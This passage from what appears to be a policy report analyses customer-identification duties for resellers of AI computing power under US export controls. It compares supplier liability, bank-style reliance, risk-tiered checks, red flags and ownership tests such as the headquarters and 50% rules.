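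The estimate omits the foreign resellers' own costs. BIS could not count those companies because providers treat the information as confidential. BIS also assumed that an employee would need an average of 20 minutes to identify a customer, verify the answers and record them. That may be enough time to compare a registration document with a public register, but it would rarely be enough to trace a Thai company through two holding companies to a parent in China.

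### Objections and the proposal's fate

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of companies, users who value their privacy and ultimately national security. The complaint about breadth has some merit, because BIS meant its definition to include services that speed up websites or translate domain names into network addresses. Companies with no AI chips would therefore have had to identify every foreign customer. A rule limited to large rentals of advanced chips would avoid much of that burden.

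BSA, a software trade group, also asked for changes to the programme, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024). Some commenters had made a more basic objection in 2021, that skilled hackers would get past identity checks. Others feared that customers would move to foreign clouds, particularly because the government would gain the power to ban accounts from whole countries. An overseas affiliate of a large group would find it much harder than a hacker to invent an identity, because it usually has a registered office and wants a stable contract in its own name. It may still have good reason not to disclose its parent company.

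BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which contained the main instruction behind the proposed duties on foreign resellers and reports on training runs. His own 2021 order also refers to people who sublet cloud services, so it could still support a narrower version. For now, no reseller has to follow the proposal, though it is useful as a design.

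### Making each reseller answer for itself

Export law is closer to the second approach, in which each company is responsible for its own transactions and its own knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip sales to China, partly follows this approach, since the buyers run their own customer checks.

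This approach assigns the checks to the company best placed to do them. The Malaysian broker can ask the Thai subsidiary for its ownership chart, and it does not have to show its customer list to a larger competitor. But careful checks cost money and lose sales. A broker that asks few questions can attract customers whom other sellers have turned away. Its suppliers share the revenue and face little legal risk as long as they don't learn of any red flags.

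This problem is smaller under the November 2026 remote-access rule, because chip sellers are expected to do due diligence "two layers deep", as National Law Review puts it. In the example, whoever sells chips to the cloud company must look at the cloud company's customers, including the Singapore reseller.

The licence requirement covers indirect access, but the checks that BIS expressly describes concern who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If Singaporeans own the reseller, those checks raise no concern, even though the Thai subsidiary is using every chip. A cautious chip seller would therefore also ask whether the data centre's customers resell computing power.

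### Relying on someone else's checks: the bank model

Banks can sometimes use another institution's checks instead of repeating them. US rules allow this if the reliance is reasonable and the other institution is supervised by a federal regulator, has its own anti-money-laundering programme, and certifies every year that it is doing the checks. The international standard, set by the Financial Action Task Force, leaves ultimate responsibility with the bank that relies on the checks. US regulators have been more lenient, and said in 2003 that they would not hold a bank responsible for the other institution's failures if the bank had met the conditions.

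Banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time it opens another account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ended that requirement with an order of 13 February 2026, announced in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. According to DLA Piper (2026), a bank must still identify and verify the owners when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for it. In the last case, the bank may reuse the information it holds if the customer certifies that the information is still accurate, and it must keep a record of the certification.

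The February order lets a bank rely on its own earlier work. A FinCEN proposal of November 2026 would also let banks take ownership data from third parties, again if the customer certifies it. Applied to cloud resale, this approach would let the Singapore reseller use an ownership file compiled by the broker once the Thai subsidiary had confirmed it. Certification saves everyone from collecting the same documents again and creates a written statement that the customer may later have to answer for. But it adds no independent evidence, because the company that confirms the file is the one with a reason to leave something out.

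Resellers could copy the annual certifications, the record-keeping and the duty to look again when doubts arise, but not the supervision. A bank that relies on another bank's checks knows that government examiners visit the other bank and can punish it if those checks are poor. Most resellers of computing power need no licence, and no examiner looks at their customer files. The US cloud company would therefore have only the Singapore reseller's word and whatever it could find out itself.

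The bank rules on reliance also assume that both institutions deal with the same customer, but in a chain of resellers, the Thai subsidiary is a customer of the broker alone. A closer parallel is correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another and handles payments for that bank's customers, whom it has never met. The first bank generally examines the second bank's controls rather than identifying each of its customers. This arrangement also depends on the second bank having a supervisor.

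Governments could create that supervision for resellers, but they would first have to decide who needed permission to trade. Rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, are following that order. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with four other agencies, would set customer identification rules for stablecoin issuers, which already need official permission to issue the tokens. Without a similar system for computing power, independent audits are the nearest substitute, and a supplier that stays liable would be unwise to rely on a reseller that refuses them.

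### The same chain under each approach

The table lists what each company in the example would have to do. The first column of duties follows the narrow reading of the 2024 proposal.

| Company | Supplier answers for its resellers | Each reseller answers for itself | Sellers may rely on others' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Identify the Singapore reseller and its owners; certify its programme every year | Identify the reseller; follow up any red flags | Identify the reseller; obtain its findings on later customers and judge whether to trust them |
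| Singapore reseller | Identify the broker and its owners; report any large training run it knows of | Identify the broker; follow up any red flags | Identify the broker; collect its findings on the subsidiary and pass them on |
| Malaysian broker | No clear duty | Identify the subsidiary and its parent | Identify the subsidiary and its parent; certify the findings |
| Where the subsidiary's name stops | With the broker, if the broker asked for it | With the broker | With the first company that does not pass it on |

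The cloud company regularly learns the subsidiary's name only under the third approach, and only because it has chosen to rely on the broker's work and needs to see it. If it had to identify only the reseller, it would have no reason to ask. All three approaches also depend on the broker asking the subsidiary the right question. If the broker asks for shareholders and receives the name of a holding company in Singapore, every company above the broker will rely on that answer.

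### Contract terms that carry information further

A supplier can use its contracts to obtain information that the law does not require anyone to give it. The simplest way is to limit resale. The cloud company could let the Singapore reseller rent chips to companies that will use them, but require the reseller to get its written consent before renting to another reseller. The cloud company would then learn about the broker before the broker had any chips to offer. A consent requirement is usually better than a total ban, which would shut out brokers that do useful work by combining small orders.

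Another term would require the reseller to disclose its customers and their customers. For the November 2026 rule, the most useful facts are each user's legal name, its ultimate parent, where that parent is headquartered, and how much processing performance the user can access. The reseller should have to supply these before access begins and again when a user's ownership changes. If the reseller fears losing those customers to the cloud company, an independent firm could hold the names and pass on only the totals for each country.

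The cloud company has no contract with the broker, so it would have to require the reseller to put the same terms in the broker's contract, along with a requirement that the broker put them in the subsidiary's. Lawyers call these flow-down clauses. They depend on each company being willing to enforce them against its own customer, unless the contracts also give the cloud company a right to enforce them directly.

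Audit rights let the supplier check what the reseller has told it. An auditor could compare a sample of the reseller's customer files with its invoices and access logs. It could also add up the chips assigned to named users. If the reseller leases 800 chips and can account for only 500, someone is using the other 300. Such an audit can expose customers missing from the files and careless checks, but it may miss a customer that supported false answers with convincing documents.

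The supplier also needs the right to cut off access. The 2024 proposal would have required it to end some reseller relationships within 30 days, and the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies what contractual difficulties this would cause. One difficulty is that the reseller's other customers, who may include hospitals and universities, would also lose service. A contract can limit this harm by letting the supplier suspend one user while it investigates. The contract should also make a reseller's failure to answer reasonable questions grounds for suspension. Otherwise, the supplier may have to prove a breach with information that only the reseller holds.

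A supplier's bargaining power will determine how many of these terms it can get. A large American cloud company can refuse to deal with a reseller that will not accept them. But a reseller that rents the whole of a small data centre knows that the owner would lose all its income by cutting the reseller off.

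## Matching the depth of checks to risk, at sign-up and afterwards

It is reasonable to require audit rights and lists of downstream customers from a reseller leasing 800 chips, but not from someone renting one chip for a weekend. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, the weekend rental brings in about $96, while renting out 2,000 of them for a year brings in about $35 million. A day of a compliance officer's time would cost more than the weekend rental brings in, but would be a tiny fraction of the revenue from the large contract.

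Banks have the same problem and deal with it through a risk-based approach, which means they match the depth of their checks to the likely harm.

### A method borrowed from banks

The approach comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws. Since 2012 the first recommendation has asked each country to assess where money laundering is most likely, and each bank to do the same for its own customers. Risky customers get enhanced due diligence, in which the bank asks where their money came from, a senior manager must approve the account, and staff review it more often. For a customer that looks safe, such as a listed company that already publishes its accounts, the bank may do fewer checks or do them later. It cannot skip the checks entirely, and it cannot use the lighter version once it suspects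 something.

The alternative is one rule for everyone. The 2024 cloud identification proposal came close to this, because it would have required providers to collect the same minimum information from every foreign customer, whether the customer rented a web server or a thousand chips. A single rule is easy to teach and audit, but it wastes effort on harmless customers. If it has a cut-off, customers also know exactly what to stay under. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began breaking theirs into smaller ones, which bankers call "structuring" (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

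A weakness of the risk-based approach is that the seller grades its own customers and earns more if it grades them leniently. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. If a reseller writes down its criteria in advance and records how each customer met them, an inspector can at least test its grading.

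Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that companies renting out computing power run full checks on any customer whose total use approached the amount needed to train GPT-4, then a leading model, and light checks on everyone else. They argued against banning Chinese companies from American clouds, because those companies would turn to other suppliers and the US would lose sight of what they were doing. They repeated part of this case in a comment to the Commerce Department. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, they point out that a government can control where chips first go but not who gets them next, whereas a cloud provider can restrict access for as long as the service runs.

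Heim and other colleagues widened the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They saw compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. The technical tasks they examined included verifying identity, classifying workloads (such as telling training from everyday use), and tracking how much computing power each customer uses.

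US law has since adopted part of this proposal. The November 2026 remote-access rule requires a licence above a fixed amount of computing power and expects data centres to know who owns their customers. It is stricter than Egan and Heim proposed, because it covers every company from a restricted country, whereas they would have required licences only for companies on the Entity List. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is also much lower than theirs. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Renting enough H100s to pass the rule's threshold costs about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each, and the customer passes the threshold on the first day of the rental.

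Other parts of their plan have not become law. American providers still have no general duty to verify who their customers are or to report high-risk customers to the government.

### What raises the risk

Volume matters most, because a customer needs many chips working together to train a leading model. But a reseller that counts chips instead of total processing performance (TPP) will treat very different orders alike. Sixty-four H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 1 million, while 64 of Nvidia's newer B300s have about 3.5 million.

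A long contract gives a customer time to finish a large training run, which can take months. The legal threshold does not depend on time, but a reseller can still consider contract length when deciding how thoroughly to check a customer. Long contracts are also easier to check, because both sides expect to negotiate and the customer can wait a week for an answer.

Dedicated capacity, where one customer has whole machines to itself, is riskier than shared capacity. The customer usually controls the machines and installs its own software, and a fast network often connects the machines, making them well suited to training. On a shared service, the reseller's system assigns the jobs, so the reseller can see how many chips each job requests and how long it runs.

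Location affects the odds that a customer will pass the computing power on. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends extra checks especially for customers outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. But location alone is weak evidence, because most companies in Malaysia or Thailand that rent chips have nothing to do with a restricted country, and a company in an allied country may have a parent in China.

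Opaque ownership is a bigger concern than foreign ownership. If a customer names its parent in Shenzhen, the reseller has the information it needs to apply the law. But the reseller can't tell which rules apply to a customer owned by an unexplained holding company, so it has to look for signs of hidden control.

A customer's right to resell makes every other factor harder to judge, because the reseller can assess that customer but not its future buyers. A small company with resale rights may therefore deserve more attention than a large one that will use all the chips itself.

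Banks often add such factors into a score, but good marks for six of them can hide a serious problem with the seventh. If a company in an allied country wants a modest number of older chips but refuses to name its parent, its score will look reassuring, even though the refusal matters more than everything else in the file. It is safer to let some facts put a customer in the highest tier by themselves.

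### Three customers, three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration. No regulator has prescribed it, and a reseller would have to adjust the boundaries to its own business.

| Tier | Customers | What the reseller collects and checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Up to 130,000 TPP (eight H100s), for their own use | Name, telephone number, country and payment card; for a company, its registration number and where its ultimate parent is headquartered; an automatic search of sanctions and export lists | Software, with staff handling possible matches |
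| Standard | Up to 6,000,000 TPP (378 H100s), for their own use | The basic checks, plus an extract from the company register, an ownership chart, identity documents for the main owners, the names of the people who will log in, and a signed statement of use | A trained compliance employee |
| Enhanced | More than 6,000,000 TPP, any right to resell, or unclear ownership | The standard checks, plus register extracts for every company in the ownership chain, accounts, evidence of funding, the customer's own KYC procedures, a list of its users and their parents, and a site visit or independent audit | A senior manager and an export-control lawyer |

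Even the basic tier includes a question for companies about their ultimate parent, because many small customers from restricted countries can add up to a large total at one site. Holland & Knight (2026) advises resellers as well as exporters to check the corporate structure and headquarters of their customers and end users.

Suppose a student in Manila rents one H100 for a weekend for coursework. One chip has about 0.13% of the computing power at which the licence requirement begins. The reseller's software checks the student's name and payment card, and the student can start work within minutes. If 40 more people claiming to be students then sign up with the same card, the reseller should treat them all as one customer and move that customer up a tier.

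A software firm in Kuala Lumpur rents 64 H100s for three months to build a customer service system in Malay. That is about 8% of the threshold. The compliance employee compares the firm's ownership chart with the company register, finds two founders and an investment fund with a 20% stake, and then checks where the fund is based. If it is based in Beijing, the sale can normally go ahead, but the reseller should record the stake, as with any minority holding from a restricted country.

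The last customer is the Singapore affiliate of a foreign group. It reserves 2,000 H100s for a year and wants the right to resell whatever it doesn't need. The order comes to 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. Both its size and the resale right put it in the enhanced tier.

If the ultimate parent is in China, someone must obtain a licence before the service starts, however detailed the customer file is. If the parent is in South Korea, the affiliate can use the chips for its own business without a licence for remote access, but the reseller still has to find out who will get the spare capacity. If the affiliate has no buyers yet, the reseller could approve the affiliate's own use now and require the affiliate to get the reseller's consent before each resale.

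A reseller may find that an enhanced-tier customer is acceptable, or that it cannot legally serve a basic-tier customer, for example because of sanctions.

### The May 2025 red flags

Chip sellers already have official guidance on what a deeper check involves. In May 2025, BIS published 11 red flags and steps for dealing with new customers. The guidance is not itself a regulation.

Several of the flags concern a customer's history. BIS tells sellers to watch for customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the main US controls began, or that bought many more afterwards. It also suggests checking whether the company was founded after that date, since a group that could no longer buy chips might have set it up to buy them.

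Other flags concern addresses and appearances:

- a home address, with an order too large for personal use
- an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list
- a supposed end user whose premises are a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company
- almost no presence online, or English and non-English websites that differ in suspicious ways
- a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.

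A company that rents out computing power remotely has no delivery address to examine, so it has to adapt some of these checks. It can ask where the account's users work and whether the customer has enough engineers to use what it is ordering.

BIS also says suppliers should ask a new customer for its business licence and whether it will use, stock, resell or rent out the chips. A customer that plans to resell them should name the next customer. A named person should sign the answers, and reluctance to sign may be a red flag. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the data centre or send an independent auditor to confirm what the customer has told them.

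In one of its suggested statements from 2025, BIS asked companies that rent out chips to confirm that they were not giving access for *training* AI models on behalf of restricted-country companies. The November 2026 rule covers nearly any use above its threshold, so a reseller using the 2025 wording should broaden it beyond training.

BIS also said that data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers deserved extra scrutiny. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres that size worldwide, only a minority of which host AI chips. The 10-megawatt cutoff now looks too high. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, the 758 chips needed to pass the new threshold use only about 1 megawatt.

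### The January 2026 conditions

The conditions for selling chips to China under the January 2026 rule go further, because an exporter must meet them before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider its application case by case. They apply to chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must describe the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures and give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and Macau. The rule sets no minimum, so the list must include even a user renting a single chip.

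If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give military users or listed parties remote access to such models. These terms cover who operates the chips as well as the models trained on them, which the May 2025 guidance barely addressed.

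The exporter compiles the list of users before the chips leave the United States. That works for a buyer with a few large tenants but works badly for an ordinary cloud business, which gains new customers every week. The exporter also certifies facts that mostly only the buyer can know. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of added compliance burdens and "certification risk".

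Under the rule, a company in Shanghai that wants H200s gets case-by-case review if its supplier meets all the conditions, but the company's Singapore subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial, however good the subsidiary's paperwork is. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption also remains for shipments to China from other countries. The subsidiary has better prospects if it rents computing power, because BIS reviews applications under the November 2026 remote-access rule case by case.

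### Checking again after sign-up

An exporter has to judge its customer before the chips leave, because it can't take them back. A reseller can still cut off access if it later learns that it misjudged a customer, so checks after sign-up are much more useful to a reseller than to an exporter. The November 2026 rule also makes these checks necessary, since a change of customer or owner can create a need for a licence. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect a change of use after delivery. Katten tells data centre owners to start with their existing customers.

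Some events should reopen a customer's file at once:

- a new owner, director or ultimate parent
- a request for more chips, faster chips or the right to resell
- payment from a company that the contract does not mention
- new users connecting from an unexpected country
- use that does not fit the purpose the customer gave
- a new entry on a sanctions or export list for the customer or a related company.

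Customers won't always report these events, so a reseller also needs reviews at fixed intervals. Once a year might be enough for the standard tier and once a quarter for the enhanced tier.

Much of what a reseller needs for monitoring is in its billing system. To send an invoice, it must know what type of chip a customer used, how many and for how long. Egan and Heim point out that this is enough to calculate an upper limit on the work done:

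maximum operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second for each chip

The Kuala Lumpur firm's 64 H100s, each running at about 990 trillion operations a second for 90 days, could perform at most 4.9 × 10²³ operations. The actual total will be lower because chips rarely run at full speed. The reseller can compare this limit with the firm's stated purpose. If the firm had said it only wanted to adapt a small existing model, it would be paying for far more computing power than it needed, and the reseller should ask why.

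A customer that orders a large block of chips on one fast network probably wants to train a model. Training tends to keep the whole block busy for days at a time, while a service for the public is busiest when its users are awake. This distinction has become less reliable because some training methods now require a model to generate huge numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

None of this requires the reseller to read a customer's data. It works even with confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a customer's work so that the provider can't see it. But usage data are better for showing that a customer has described itself inaccurately than for finding out whom it works for.

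Governments may get a separate check on the resellers themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A site that reports 500 chips but draws enough electricity for 5,000 would then need to explain the difference.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold, which would be 379 and 607 H100s under the November 2026 rule. They designed these warnings for a threshold based on total operations, which a customer approaches gradually as the hours add up. But a customer with 300 chips can cross the legal threshold as soon as the reseller switches on another 500. The ordering system therefore has to issue the warning, so that it can hold a new allocation until someone approves it.

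### Split orders

Any tier based on size gives customers a reason to split their orders. Suppose a group wants 2,000 H100s, and eight of its affiliates each order 250. Each order has a TPP of just under 4 million and falls in the standard tier.

If all eight buy from the same reseller, the reseller can detect the pattern by adding up orders for each ultimate parent instead of each account. It can also look for shared directors, telephone numbers, payment cards and network addresses. Egan and Heim think most providers already do something similar to catch customers who open several accounts to get around their terms.

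If the affiliates split their purchases equally among eight resellers, each reseller sees only an eighth of the total. To see the rest, the resellers would have to compare customers, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, and the resellers don't want to reveal their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without disclosing the rest. This would work if one company used the same name everywhere, but eight affiliates with eight names would produce no match unless the resellers compared the names of their customers' ultimate parents.

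Splitting also makes it harder for the customer to train a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between separate data centres are usually too slow for that. For running finished models, or for many small experiments, eight separate blocks are almost as good as one. A size threshold is therefore better at stopping a restricted group from training one very large model than at limiting its total use of chips.

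### Cost, privacy and mistakes

Banking shows how expensive customer checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They expected the burden in computing to be light because only a handful of customers would reach their proposed threshold, and the providers serving them were very large companies. That argument is weaker now that a few racks of recent equipment can pass the legal threshold. Matching the depth of checks to risk is a better way to limit the burden, since even a $50,000 review of the 2,000-chip contract would cost about 0.14% of the year's rent.

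Identity documents raise privacy concerns, as customers' data does. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the owners' dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. A reseller with ten employees may not be able to protect passport scans from thieves. It could pay a specialist to verify the documents and keep only a record of what the specialist checked and when. That would reduce the risk of theft, although the specialist would hold passport scans from many resellers.

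Mistakes are probably the most serious problem with customer checks, because they mostly affect honest foreign customers. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 foreign business customers, ten of whom secretly work for restricted groups. A check that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag nine guilty customers and about 50 innocent ones, so fewer than one in six flagged customers would be guilty.

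Some of the May 2025 red flags are likely to catch many legitimate customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so every AI start-up founded in response to it was founded after BIS's October 2022 date and had received no advanced chips before then. A reseller that sees such a flag should ask the customer about it, and a good answer should settle the matter.

Resellers may refuse whole groups of customers rather than assess each one's risk. Banks have often done this, closing the accounts of groups such as small money-transfer companies because it was cheaper than assessing them one by one. The FATF has criticised this as a misuse of the risk-based approach. A reseller could turn away every customer with a Chinese director, including many whom the law allows it to serve. Giving customers written reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal would help, but a reseller that loses little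 by refusing has no strong incentive to offer either.

A risk-based system should also reward customers that have proved trustworthy, but US policy has recently become less generous to them. National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, a programme that approved data centres in advance. The general version of the programme remains.

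Small resellers have to spread the fixed costs of lawyers, screening software and trained staff over fewer sales. A reseller whose entire stock is 500 H100s has about 7.9 million TPP, which is too little to pass the threshold unless its site is linked to others. It still has to apply the older test and watch for a restricted-country customer that uses more than half of the site. It could avoid the most expensive checks by refusing all enhanced-tier customers, but those customers bring the largest contracts, and the big cloud companies already have the staff to check them.

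## Ownership and headquarters tests

A reseller with a customer's ownership chart still has to work out what it means in law. That depends on the test, and the same company can pass one test and fail another. The test for advanced chips is where the corporate group has its headquarters. For US sanctions and the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, it is whether restricted parties own at least half of the company. The bank rule requires identifying individuals who own at least a quarter of the company or run it.

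### The headquarters test for advanced chips

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a D:5 country. The BIS regulation gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but operating elsewhere. The test sets no ownership percentage, and for physical shipments it has no equivalent of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

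The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and companies began asking whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement had applied throughout and covers every destination outside the United States. It allowed data centre operators acting in good faith to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

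Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advises companies that read the 2025 announcement more generously to review their recent sales. The law firm also thinks BIS's reference to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure may mean more enforcement is coming.

The November 2026 remote-access rule uses the same wording, so a seller that has correctly identified a customer's ultimate parent for a chip sale can use the same answer for a rental. Crowell & Moring recommends finding these parents by analysing the customer's ultimate beneficial ownership. This is a sensible start, but the search can end with a person instead of a company. If a Chinese citizen personally owns all of a Singapore company, the company has no corporate parent in China, and the test depends on where the Singapore company itself has its headquarters.

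### Two rules with a 50% threshold

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, keeps a list of "blocked" persons. Americans must freeze these persons' property and generally may not deal with them. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says that under OFAC's 50 percent rule, an unlisted company also counts as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Sanctions cover services as well as goods, so an American reseller generally can't rent even one chip to such a company.

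Until September 2025, export controls normally allowed a legally separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List to receive goods that its parent could not. The Affiliates Rule then extended the parent's restrictions to any foreign company "at least 50 percent owned directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" by listed parties (BIS, 2025). The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parts of the sanctions list. A listing on the Pentagon's 1260H list alone does not trigger it.

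BIS modelled its test on OFAC's, but the consequences are narrower. The Affiliates Rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items under US export control. A reseller that only rents out computing power may therefore rarely need to apply the rule to its own customers, but its chip supplier would have to apply it to the reseller before shipping anything.

Control alone does not trigger either rule. A listed company that appoints most of a customer's board but owns only 40% of its shares does not bring the customer under the Affiliates Rule. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still directs exporters to make sure that goods sent to a company with a significant listed shareholder are not really meant for that shareholder. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS treats significant minority stakes and shared directors as red flags.

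A seller may also know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not know how much. BIS added Red Flag 29 to its guidance for this case. The seller must find out the percentage, obtain a licence or confirm that a licence exception applies. A seller that never hears about the listed owner can still break the rule, just as it can when the customer itself is listed. Liability is strict, and Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* explains that the seller's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty.

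### The Affiliates Rule's suspension

The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks. In late October 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earth minerals. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to last a year.

The Affiliates Rule remains suspended. On the day the first suspension was due to expire, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which gives the new end date as 10 January 2027. BIS did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule, but said it would do so in later rulemakings. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will return in its original form.

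The trade truce also expires on the new date. China has made a similarly short extension, keeping its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on hold until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The two governments are negotiating a longer truce, so another extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension is quite possible. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool and warns that BIS could revive, revise or suspend it again at short notice.

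In the meantime, BIS has gone back to its earlier standard. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that a listing now covers the named company and any part of it that is not "legally distinct", such as a branch. A separately registered subsidiary is not covered, even if a listed company owns all of it. The position of branches is less settled, because BIS said in an answer quoted by ArentFox Schiff that before the Affiliates Rule, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia had generally *not* been covered unless BIS had listed the office too. A cautious seller will treat a branch as part of the listed company, since a branch has no separate legal existence.

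Sellers with long contracts have to plan before they know what will happen in January. A server shipped in December to a company whose majority owner is on the Entity List may not need a licence under the list, while an identical server shipped in February may need one. National Law Review recommends that exporters identify open orders with delivery dates on or after 10 January and check that their contracts let them hold or cancel those shipments.

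### The bank rule

The "ownership prong" of the US rule for banks requires them to identify individuals rather than parent companies. A bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns "25 percent or more of the equity interests" of a corporate customer. A customer can have at most four such owners and may have none.

Under the "control prong", the bank must also identify one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the customer, such as its chief executive or finance chief, regardless of who owns the shares. The customer chooses which manager to name, and that person may take instructions from someone else.

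The rule does not apply to resellers of computing power, but it matters here because they often copy bank forms or buy identity checks designed for banks, and because the 2024 cloud identification proposal used a similar definition.

### Three ownership charts

The numerical examples below show how the tests differ when a cloud company checks a foreign reseller that wants to rent chips. The restricted owners are companies headquartered in China. The examples also assume that OFAC has blocked these owners, that they are on the Entity List, and that the Affiliates Rule is back in force, because being Chinese would not be enough to trigger either 50% rule.

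| Test | A parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the reseller | Two restricted owners hold 30% and 25% | A restricted group supplies 90% of the money and holds no shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Restricted | Probably not restricted, unless the owners are connected | Unclear |
| OFAC's 50 percent rule | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Affiliates Rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
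| Bank rule, ownership | Names anyone who owns about 69.4% or more of the parent | Names anyone who owns at least 83.3% of the larger owner or all of the smaller one | Names nobody from the group |
| Bank rule, control | Names one manager of the reseller | Names one manager of the reseller | Names one manager of the reseller |

If a restricted parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a reseller, the reseller is restricted under both 50% rules. The parent's economic share of the reseller is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but neither rule multiplies stakes along the chain. The parent's stake makes the holding company restricted, and the holding company's stake then makes the reseller restricted. The Affiliates Rule expressly counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are already covered because of their own ownership, and OFAC applies its rule in the same way.

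Both 50% rules test for an unbroken chain of stakes of at least half, which has an odd result. If the parent owned 49% of the holding company and the holding company owned all of the reseller, the parent's economic share would rise from 36% to 49%, yet neither rule would apply.

For this chart, the headquarters test leads to the same result as the 50% rules, although BIS has set no percentage threshold for it. The parent can outvote all other owners of the holding company, and the holding company can do the same at the reseller, so the parent very likely counts as the ultimate parent.

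The bank rule does multiply ownership stakes, which can mislead here. If the parent's founder owns 60% of the parent, her share of the reseller is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. That is below 25%, so she does not appear on the form. If a Singaporean investor holds the other 40% of the reseller, the form will list that investor and a local manager, and a reader would conclude that the reseller was Singaporean.

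If two listed owners hold 30% and 25% of a company, both 50% rules add the stakes together for a total of 55%, whether or not the owners know each other. Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on the more heavily restricted owner then apply to the whole company, "even if that owner holds the smaller stake", as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) puts it. If only the 30% owner is listed, the rule does not apply because the stake is below 50%, but it is still a red flag.

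The May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test contains no instruction to add up the stakes of unrelated companies. If two unrelated Chinese companies together own 55% of a reseller, and a Malaysian founder owns the other 45% and runs the business from Kuala Lumpur, the reseller probably has no ultimate parent in China. That changes if the two companies belong to one group, because the group then owns 55%. It may also change if they have agreed to vote together. The cloud company therefore needs to ask how the two owners are connected, because a list of shareholders may not show this.

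Under the bank rule, a stake of exactly 25% is enough to be named on the form, so both restricted owners would be named if they were individuals. Because they are companies, the bank has to identify the people who own them. To reach 25% of the reseller, a person would need five-sixths of the larger owner, which holds 30%, or all of the smaller one, which holds 25%. Few large companies have a shareholder of that size, so the form would probably name only the Malaysian founder.

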